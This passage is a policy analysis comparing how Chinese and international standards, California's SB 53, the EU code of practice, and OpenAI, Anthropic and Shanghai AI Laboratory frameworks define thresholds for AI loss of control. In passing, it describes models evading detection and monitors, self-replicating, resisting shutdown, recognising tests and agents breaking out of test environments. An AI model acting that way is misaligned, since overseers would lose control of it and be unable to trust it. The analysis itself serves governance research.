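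Li Bo, a senior researcher at a Chinese institute for automotive standards, cited a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key measure for automated driving. The drafters would divide this rate among the AI subsystems. A car might have three, one to perceive the road, one to predict other vehicles' movements and one to plan the car's own. If a failure in any of them caused an incident, each might be allowed one failure per 30,000 hours.

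Li's figure is 10,000 times looser than the target for level D hardware. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, his rate would allow 100 incidents a day, while the level D target would allow one dangerous hardware failure every 100 days. The two rates presumably refer to different kinds of event, but Li does not define an incident in the report. A threshold like this means little until the standard defines what counts as an incident.

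It is also uncertain how binding the result will be. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project page from the German national body, describes work begun in June 2026 under the planned number ISO/AWI TR 25026. "TR" stands for technical report, which informs readers and cannot contain requirements. The work's topic is close to the Chinese-led project's, but nothing confirms that they are the same project. If they are, the indicators would at first be only a reference for later standards.

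Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first such regulation in June 2026. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan had developed it together. These regulations face a harder test than the ISO ballot because they need a consensus vote, which one objecting country can block. China's mandatory standard builds on the regulation and requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Regulators can observe human drivers and use them as a benchmark, but they have no such benchmark for a model that might copy itself to other machines.

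### How far each explanation reaches

The ban on product limits is enough to explain why ISO/IEC 42001 has no numerical threshold. For SC 42's other texts, the best-supported explanation is the measurement problem. The functional safety committees accepted numerical thresholds for failures they could estimate, and TC260 has not published one for loss of control even though it needed no foreign votes. Voting may still have played a part, but the missing thresholds can be explained without it.

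None of this explains why the texts don't name the hazard. Age is a fair explanation for texts that SC 42 began by 2022, but it will be a poor one if the next editions also leave the hazard out. Corporate influence and reluctance to argue about values might explain why nobody proposed a clause, but the evidence for both is indirect because it comes from a European committee and from interviews about fairness.

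Some of the missing evidence may already exist. The justification study for 42001 could show whether anyone raised catastrophic risk before drafting began, because Annex SL requires the proposer of a management system standard to list known or expected opposition and any bodies that have stated it. Sorting comments on the drafts by the writers' employers as well as their countries would test the claim about corporate influence. If staff of one company wrote identical objections for several national bodies, that would be much stronger evidence than a headcount.

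If SC 42 adds loss of control to a revised ISO/IEC 23894, that would support the explanation that the texts lack catastrophic thresholds because of their age. If national bodies agree on a shutdown test and then set a passing score, the main obstacle was probably the lack of a reliable measurement. If they agree on the test but still refuse to set a score, the remaining disagreement is about how much risk to tolerate, and the ballot rules would matter much more.

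## Laws, codes and company policies that set lines on loss of control

Only TC260 works for a state, and only SC 42 needs broad agreement among countries, so comparing these two bodies alone cannot separate the effect of state backing from the effect of consensus. Texts from Brussels, California, the AI companies and a Shanghai laboratory combine the two features in other ways, and some of them contain numbers.

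### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission counts "risks related to loss of control over the model" among them, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Providers can meet this duty by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code therefore has government backing, although officials did not lead the drafting.

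The European Commission had independent experts draft its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and no clause needed approval in a ballot of national bodies. The experts describe their role in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The code lists three chairs and six vice-chairs for its safety and security chapter. One chair, Yoshua Bengio, also led the International AI Safety Report, and one vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, co-wrote the Oxford comparison of company policies and risk standards.

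ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that providers who sign the code must look for systemic risks and pay particular attention to four: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a signatory therefore cannot leave loss of control out of its assessment.

Each signatory must also define measurable risk tiers, based on what the model can do, before it decides whether to release the model. Signatories should release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. CSET points out that providers still choose how much risk to accept, but because they choose in advance, they cannot relax the limit when a launch approaches. Companies must also publish summaries of their frameworks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

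The code goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 by specifying the hazard and the kind of limit, but both leave the value to the organisation. One provider could therefore tolerate one disobeyed shutdown command in 1,000, while another could tolerate one in 100. A model that disobeyed five in 1,000 would exceed the first provider's limit but not the second's.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 does contain numbers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). A year earlier, the legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Legislators did not need every interested party to agree, but the governor could still block their bill, much as the CAC can block a framework from TC260.

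The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as SB 53 is formally named, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

An analysis by the California Assembly adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives four: helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and evading the control of its developer or user.

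Under the wording in the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 treats a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Some summaries of the law, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, list evading control alongside these figures, as if it were a catastrophic risk in itself. If an AI agent copied itself to rented servers and its developer spent a week and $3 million removing the copies, the agent would have evaded control, but the law would treat the risk as catastrophic only if such an escape could foreseeably have caused harm on that scale.

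These figures measure harm, not capability. They help a developer decide which scenarios to plan for, so a scenario with 60 likely deaths belongs in its assessment and one with 40 does not. They don't specify how good a model may become at hiding from its monitors before work must stop. Two developers could also estimate different damage from the same escape, and testing the model could not settle the disagreement.

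Legislators could change the casualty figure without any new science. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly also analysed, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but had the same $1 billion figure. Setting the number at 50 instead of 100 is a judgement about how large a disaster the law should cover. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards committees could settle such questions, but legislatures regularly settle them by majority vote.

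The law also sets a threshold that a developer can measure before training a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later modifications. California specified a number for computing capacity, whereas TC260's first framework referred only to "a certain threshold". The number determines who must comply, but a model can exceed it and still be fully under control.

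Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. Their core duty is to write and publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Other duties include reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None of these duties requires a company to stop developing a model at a given level of danger. The law also requires companies to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry-consensus best practices. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, leaves its risk criteria open.

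### How OpenAI filled in the tiers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian law and the European code. It uses California's figures, but counts only fatalities, not serious injuries. Its definition of loss of control closely follows the European wording. The framework also lists ISO 42001 among the standards that informed the company's approach.

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A Tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection across several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods,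 and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

None of these tiers sets a numerical threshold, so "reliably" could mean that a model avoids detection in 60 per cent of tests or in 99 per cent. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says that they may change substantially. It also says that its cyber and weapons tiers quantify capabilities while its loss-of-control tiers only describe them, which reflects how much harder loss of control is to measure. However, the cyber and weapons tiers are also defined in words.

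Tier 3 is also hard to identify because it depends partly on the monitors failing. If they catch a model trying to escape, they have worked at least once, but if they catch nothing, the model may be obedient or may be in Tier 3. OpenAI has generally treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, which partly addresses the problem. Applied strictly to Tier 3, this practice would put a model there whenever nobody could show that the monitors worked.

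The required response is also general. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce that risk. No loss-of-control tier has its own fixed response, such as a halt to training.

### A line with a number

An older OpenAI policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closer to a complete limit. It covers three categories of capability, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI connects self-improvement to human control because AI that speeds up AI research could create new risks faster than people can find and contain them.

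Under the policy, a model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

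This rule has all four parts of a complete limit: a hazard (research that outruns human oversight), an indicator (the time between generations), a value (one-fifth of the 2024 time) and an action (a halt). OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter interval, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, the company could develop three more generations before it met the condition. OpenAI calls the time between generations a lagging indicator. The superhuman researcher is meant to be the earlier warning, but it has no numerical threshold.

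The policy is weaker on runaway AI. OpenAI describes "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. TC260's scenario includes much of the same behaviour. OpenAI lists Autonomous Replication and Adaptation only as a research category, with no threshold, because it thinks the possible routes to harm are not yet well enough understood. It was part of a broader category, Model Autonomy, until OpenAI split that up in April 2025.

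OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only when it judges that a severe harm is plausible and that tests can closely track the potential for it. Its thresholds therefore cover only dangers that the company thinks it can test for. TC260 has no such rule and can warn readers of a danger that it cannot measure.

The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would count under the document written for regulators but not under the Preparedness Framework.

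### Who interprets a company's line

Fortune (2026) reports a dispute over another part of the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that the company should then have had safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

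The phrase appears in the policy's description of the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards, including protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and does not repeat the condition, so each side could cite part of the same table. Fortune adds that the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked alone for days, which would seem to meet the condition even on OpenAI's reading. A fixed period, such as 24 hours of unsupervised work, would have left less room for argument.

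OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Senior management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The same post announced stronger safeguards for the model's release. The halt in OpenAI's policy lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it can release a model that has crossed the threshold without breaking the policy.

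Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The company had written in 2025 that it would update the policy before any model reached a Critical level. Even so, it could revise a line just as a model was reaching it, without the agreement of any outside body.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic went further and removed a commitment that was a red line in the full sense. The first version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

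Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's announcement (2026) described the policy as voluntary, which it had always been.

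Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It keeps a threshold for AI research, defined by AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified that definition in April. Measured from OpenAI's baseline, a model generation that once took 20 weeks would take 10 at Anthropic's threshold and four at OpenAI's Critical level.

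Anthropic called the April change minor. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes another "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D", so the company had changed the definition or the limit again within months. Most of the report's discussion of misalignment is an argument. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An outsider can learn more from a careful argument like this than from a single score, but none of its stated results automatically triggers a halt.

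In November 2026, even though it had given up the pledge, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. Companies can therefore pause without a published line and can withdraw a line they have published, so outsiders cannot predict either decision from the text.

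SB 53 could make such changes harder, since a developer must implement the framework it publishes and Brookings notes that the law penalizes violations. But companies can choose what to put in the legal document. OpenAI's one-fifth limit and its halt are in the Preparedness Framework, not in the text it designates as its SB 53 framework. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a similar complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic has a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If the law penalizes broken commitments, cautious companies have a reason to leave their strictest ones out of the legal document.

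### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

A Chinese organisation outside TC260 has written explicit red lines. In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law* proposed a "yellow line" that would warn developers before a model reached a red line. Models would need only basic tests until they crossed the yellow line, and stricter assurance after that. The proposal was meant to complement policies such as Anthropic's, and it called for scientific consensus on where the lines should lie. TC260 later similarly left the criteria for catastrophic risk to further study.

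Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI turned the idea into a framework in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its three zones, which the laboratory labels green, yellow and red in its tests. As a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or public release.

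A model crosses one red line for biological risk if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework pairs this line with two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These make the line easier to test, but it is defined in words, so somebody still has to decide which score counts as crossing it. A model might answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly and yet be little help to a person in a real laboratory.

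The laboratory then applied its framework to existing models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risk areas and finds no model in the red zone. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, the area closest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for research speed. The results date from July 2025, and the laboratory acknowledges limits in its methods, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

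Unlike a company testing its own products, a laboratory can compare many models on the same scale, but it cannot stop another developer's release. Its framework is an example for others to adopt, and the restrictions at a red line take effect only if a developer accepts them.

The November 2026 successor, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), had five contributors from Concordia AI and three from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall or switch off those copies, so a red line for these models has to work before release. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still withdraw it after discovering a problem.

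### The texts side by side

The table applies the four-part test to what each text contains on loss of control or on AI research that could lead to it.

| Text | Who decides its content | Names the hazard? | Gives an indicator? | Sets a value? | Requires an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent experts in a Commission process | Yes | Partly: measurable capabilities, which each provider selects | No: each provider sets its own tiers | Yes: no release while risk is unacceptable |
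| California's SB 53 (2025) | Legislature and governor | Yes: a model evades control | Yes, for harm: casualties and damage | Yes: more than 50 people or $1 billion | Partly: assess, publish and report, but no halt |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | One company | Yes | Partly: autonomy and ability to avoid detection, in words | No | Partly: no deployment while risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | One company | Yes, for self-improvement | Yes: time per model generation | Yes: one-fifth of the 2024 time | Yes: halt until safeguards are specified |
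| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | One company | Yes, for automated AI research | Yes: rate of progress | Yes in April 2026: a doubling, since updated | Partly: risk reports, without the former pause pledge |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Two organisations | Yes: uncontrolled AI research | Partly: evaluations | Not in the sample red line, which is in words | Partly: possible limits on development or release |

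### What the numbers have in common

State-backed rules do not reliably include numerical limits. California set figures for harm, but the EU left the values to providers, and TC260 has published none for loss of control. Having a small group write the rules does not reliably produce numbers either, since the code's nine chairs and vice-chairs left the limits open. Individual companies have the most precise capability limits, yet OpenAI uses a number for research speed and words for deception and escape. It wrote both kinds of limit without needing anyone else's vote, so voting cannot explain why only one has a number.

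The numbered limits all use things people can count, whether casualties, dollars, computing operations or weeks. OpenAI can time the gap between two models, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how well a model could hide its intentions. Similarly, in the functional safety standards, consensus committees accepted failure rates for hardware but relied on work procedures for software.

The sample is small, however, and the texts influenced one another. OpenAI adopted European and Californian wording, and the Shanghai proposal built on Anthropic's policy. The lack of a numerical threshold for deception in these texts could therefore partly reflect shared drafting habits. The evidence would be stronger if an organisation with no link to them had also tried and failed to find one.

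How long a line lasts depends more on who sets it. California's legislature would have to pass another law to change its figure of 50, whereas Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge by publishing a new version of its own policy. A firm's line is also exposed to competition in a way that a law covering all its rivals is not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far safeguards can fall, but one company's choice can still weaken another's limit.

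### Calls for a common limit

By November 2026, AI companies were asking for rules that would bind their competitors. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with safeguards that developers would have to demonstrate before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Amodei published legislative proposals on the same day. Mathur writes that they would let regulators block training, internal use or release where they judged the risk unacceptable, and would limit self-improving AI.

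OpenAI suggested perplexity as part of the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to two. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before going below it.

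The measure is easy to calculate but leaves out much of what matters for control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure's values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could plan a long deception. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's published values come from internal code that outsiders cannot verify, and that the company's proposal does not say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

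## How a Chinese framework becomes a standard or a binding rule

The Chinese standards committee TC260 can add an item from one of its frameworks to a plan for new standards, then call for organisations to draft the standard. The result is usually a voluntary GB/T standard, which officials can later upgrade to a mandatory GB standard. Ministries can also write an administrative rule that binds companies directly. Officials do not have to follow this order or take up every item, and loss of control has moved only part of the way through the process since 2024.

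### The standards plan after version 1.0

Four months after releasing version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 asked for comments on a draft plan called the AI Security Standards System (V1.0). SESEC reports that the consultation ran from 26 January to 21 February 2025. The plan followed the framework's classes of risk, three of them inherent in the technology (models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four arising from its use. The framework put uncontrollable AI under ethics, one of the four classes for use, so the plan had a category for standards on it, but a standard on discrimination could have filled that category just as well.

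The first standards to come out of the plan covered the labelling of AI-generated content, and Sheehan and Singer found that some of them were already in force by October 2025. Labelling is much easier to check than a model's ability to escape. An inspector can see whether a video carries a label, but someone would have to define escape and design a test for it before anyone could inspect a model.

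### What became of the grading standard

TC260 moved faster after version 2.0, calling within ten days for organisations to draft a risk-grading standard. It published the draft on 15 July 2026, about ten months later. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) describes the draft's main content as a series of steps for classifying an application. It is unconfirmed whether those steps include numerical boundaries between the grades. If they do, the numbers most likely concern the scale of use, since a regulator can count users or transactions.

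The closing date for comments is also in doubt. China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, gives 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month window unusually long, perhaps because TC260 expects many comments from industry. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date. However, 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, so 2027 may be an error. If comments closed in 2026, TC260 could already be revising the text, whereas a 2027 deadline would make a final standard unlikely before 2028.

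Framework 2.0 graded AI safety risks in general, while the draft, as its title indicates, grades AI applications. This matters for loss of control because models still under test, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, might not receive a grade.

The industry ministry has meanwhile approved its own grading scheme in YD/T 7173-2026, an industry standard on managing AI risks that took effect on 1 November 2026 (Song, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. Under the standard, developers and users of AI sort each risk they identify into one of four grades (serious, high, medium or low) and treat any unacceptable risk as a hazard to be dealt with. The standard also lists eight qualities that an AI system should have, including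 controllability.

In Song's examples, a small loss of property or reputation for an organisation is a low risk, while a halt to its key business, a leak of critical data or severe damage to its property is a serious one. By these examples, an agent that copied itself to another company's servers and ran up a small bill would pose a low risk, even though it had escaped, because the grade depends on the damage done to organisations. An early escape may do very little damage.

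### The agent policy of May 2026

Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that the joint policy on AI agents of 8 May 2026 stresses safety and controllability as principles. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with others such as data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Its Chinese title uses the word for "opinions", a common name for policy documents that direct officials and set expectations for companies. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

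If a travel agent program starts buying tickets that nobody asked for, its developer should, under the policy, be able to notice the purchases, step in, stop any more and get the money back. This is a more concrete duty than TC260's call for monitoring and early warning, because an inspector could stage such a fault and watch what happened. But the accounts of the policy give no time limit, so a developer could claim to have improved even if it took a month to notice the purchases.

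According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the policy divides agents by sector. In high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, agents will be subject to mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. In low-risk sectors, companies will regulate themselves. A recall is a real sanction that would suit a faulty agent bought by a hospital. The article also gives a target of 70 per cent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027.

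### A mandatory standard for agents

Seven weeks after the policy, the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) added a mandatory standard on the security of agent applications to its plan. The notice of 27 June lists 29 projects, most of them for machinery. It gives the agent standard 18 months, the longest period of any, which would put completion around the end of 2027. The CAC is in charge and has entrusted the work to TC260. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, leads the drafting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC, which also helped write TC260's frameworks.

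The notice has a column for any standard that a new one replaces. The entry for agents is blank, whereas a project on fitting orthopaedic braces lists a voluntary GB/T standard. The agent project therefore appears to skip the voluntary stage, which saves time but leaves companies without a trial period with an earlier version of the tests. TC260 did release a practice guideline on deploying and using agents on 1 July, four days after the notice. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says that the guideline covers the whole life of an agent, from assessment to decommissioning, but it is guidance for users and not a national standard.

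*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article in China's posts and telecoms newspaper, gives the most detailed description of the mandatory standard. The standard will cover agent products and services for the public. Its drafters aim to turn broad safety "red lines" into technical requirements that companies can carry out and testers can check, and the results would give regulators a legal basis for market access. TC260's frameworks leave out almost exactly this step. The article justifies the standard by citing information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent, but does not mention self-replication or resistance to shutdown.

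TC260 does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, so there is no test or limit to assess. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 metrics in four groups, to be checked through static, dynamic and attack-and-defence tests. Its four named authors work for China Mobile and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an informational draft, which has no formal standing. Nothing ties the metrics to the mandatory standard, but they suggest that China Mobile, which leads the project, would have some earlier work to build on.

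If the standard continues to cover only services for the public, it will miss some of the cases that worry TC260 most, such as developers' internal agents and agents under evaluation. Version 3.0 of the framework, which describes models breaking out of test environments, came out eleven weeks after the notice. The drafters still have time to use it, although widening the scope might require a change to the approved plan.

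### Identity codes

One part of agent governance has gone from guidance to an official check in less than five months. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find each other and use tools. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standards are meant to create a single identity system for all agents. They are marked GB/Z, for guidance, which is weaker than GB/T. On 21 July officials issued the first codes, about 2,000 of them, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026).

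In November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. According to the technology site Yesky (2026), these devices must pass compatibility checks before they can connect to the network, and their agents should have a unique code in line with the GB/Z standards. To push an agent update to devices already in use, a company must send the ministry a plan and go through an expert assessment before it offers the service in full. The market regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory when the time is right.

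An identity code would help investigators identify who was responsible for a runaway agent, but it would not stop the agent. Identity codes moved quickly because they are easy to check and companies want them. Agents from different makers often cannot work together, and common codes help fix that, so Xiaomi, Lenovo and others helped write the standards. A limit on self-replication would not benefit these companies commercially in the same way.

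### The human driver as a yardstick

Automated driving has already been through every stage. The market regulator and the Standardization Administration have approved GB 44721-2026, the mandatory version of the 2024 standard, to take effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the mandatory standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, and at Level 4, where the system needs no human backup within the conditions it was designed for. It excludes automated parking.

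China's mandatory safety standard for L3 and L4 automated driving holds systems to the level of a competent and attentive driver. IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* (2026) describes the standard's three kinds of check. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, then the product's safety file. Independent laboratories also run confirmation tests in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads, using three voluntary GB/T standards as their test methods. The mandatory standard can stay fairly short and general because the voluntary ones contain the procedures.

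The yardstick is in words, but testers can turn it into a number. If, for illustration, competent and attentive drivers had one injury crash per million kilometres on a certain type of road, a tester would need about 3 million kilometres without such a crash to be 95 per cent confident that a system does better. A hundred cars each covering 300 kilometres a day would take 100 days. That is expensive but possible, which is one reason testers combine road trials with simulation.

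The standard also covers a limited form of control. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over, and the standard specifies when a system must switch to a strategy that minimizes risk, such as stopping the car. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a check that the supervisor is watching and a rule for when the agent must halt. Neither requires measuring the agent's intelligence. The agent version would be harder to test only if the agent had some reason to resist halting, which a car's braking routine does not.

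Regulators also had experience to draw on, since China conditionally approved two Level 3 car models in 2025, before it had a mandatory standard (Anadolu, 2026). If the agent standard is ready in December 2027 and companies get the same eleven months to prepare as carmakers, it would apply from about November 2028, more than four years after TC260 first described AI that seeks control.

### Why generated content has a pass rate

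Chinese regulators set numerical thresholds for AI when they want them. The voluntary standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, grew out of a TC260 technical document of February 2024 that set several. A provider had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank and show that at least 90 per cent of the model's answers were acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to decline, and could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The national standard probably kept these rates, but this is unconfirmed.

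Pass rates suit tests of content better than tests for loss of control. A tester can write a question, read the answer and judge it whether or not the model noticed the test, although a clever model could behave differently in use. Some failures are also officially tolerable. Under the 2024 document, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. A model that ignored 100 shutdown commands in 1,000 would be alarming, so the permitted failure rate for control would have to be close to zero.

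The difficulty of testing is probably only part of the explanation. Content has been the main concern of China's binding AI rules, so regulators had a strong reason to choose a number even if it was somewhat arbitrary. They also needed a pass mark because providers must file generative AI services with the authorities, and officials have to decide which filings to accept. Nobody in China yet makes a similar decision about whether a model is controllable enough to release.

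In a Legal Daily column, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, Zhao (2026) reports that the national informatization plan for the next five years calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and services that imitate human companionship. If agents go through filing as chatbots do, officials will need a pass mark for them too. Zhao considers cyberattacks by runaway agents especially dangerous because an agent can probe for weaknesses without tiring while defenders still rely on human labour.

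The table applies the four-part test to the texts that go beyond a framework. It leaves out the grading draft because the draft's contents are too unclear to judge.

| Text | Names the hazard? | Gives an indicator? | Sets a value? | Requires an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Yes: "operational loss of control" | Partly: improper behaviour, not defined in published accounts | None reported | Partly: discover, intervene, block and recover |
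| Industry standard YD/T 7173-2026 | Partly: controllability is one of eight qualities | Partly: harm to organisations | In words: four grades | Partly: analyse, grade and respond to risks |
| Mandatory agent standard (in drafting) | Partly: uncontrolled permissions, departures from intent | Not yet public | Not yet public | Would control access to the market |
| Automated driving, GB 44721-2026 | Yes: unsafe driving | Yes: performance in simulated, track and road tests | Yes: a competent, attentive driver | Yes: no lawful sale without compliance |
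| Generated content (2024 document behind GB/T 45654-2025) | Yes: unlawful or harmful answers | Yes: share of sampled answers that pass | Yes: 90 per cent | Partly: voluntary, but useful to officials who review filings |

### Where the path breaks

TC260's scenario of AI that competes with people for control does not appear to have reached any published standard or draft. The threshold in its 2024 proposal for registering powerful systems still has no known value. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 have reappeared, but in a voluntary pact. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations announced the pact in November 2026 and that it includes automatic cut-offs for abnormal agent behaviour.

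The missing measurement explains why these items have no numerical threshold, but not why they have produced no duty, since Chinese regulators impose duties without numbers elsewhere. In September 2025, Version 2.0 warned that people might become emotionally dependent on human-like AI. Seven months later, in April 2026, five government departments issued binding rules on such services, including requirements for security assessments and filings, according to Xinhua. The framework may not have caused the rules. Still, the same departments could have required developers to assess whether a new model resists shutdown and to file the result, without defining an acceptable result.

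Regulators may have held back from a rule on runaway AI because of who would be affected. Rules on companion chatbots apply to a product that is already on the market and has obvious victims, including children. A rule on runaway AI would fall on the few companies that train China's most capable models, before those models had done any harm. No official has given this as the reason, though it would fit TC260's priority on innovation.

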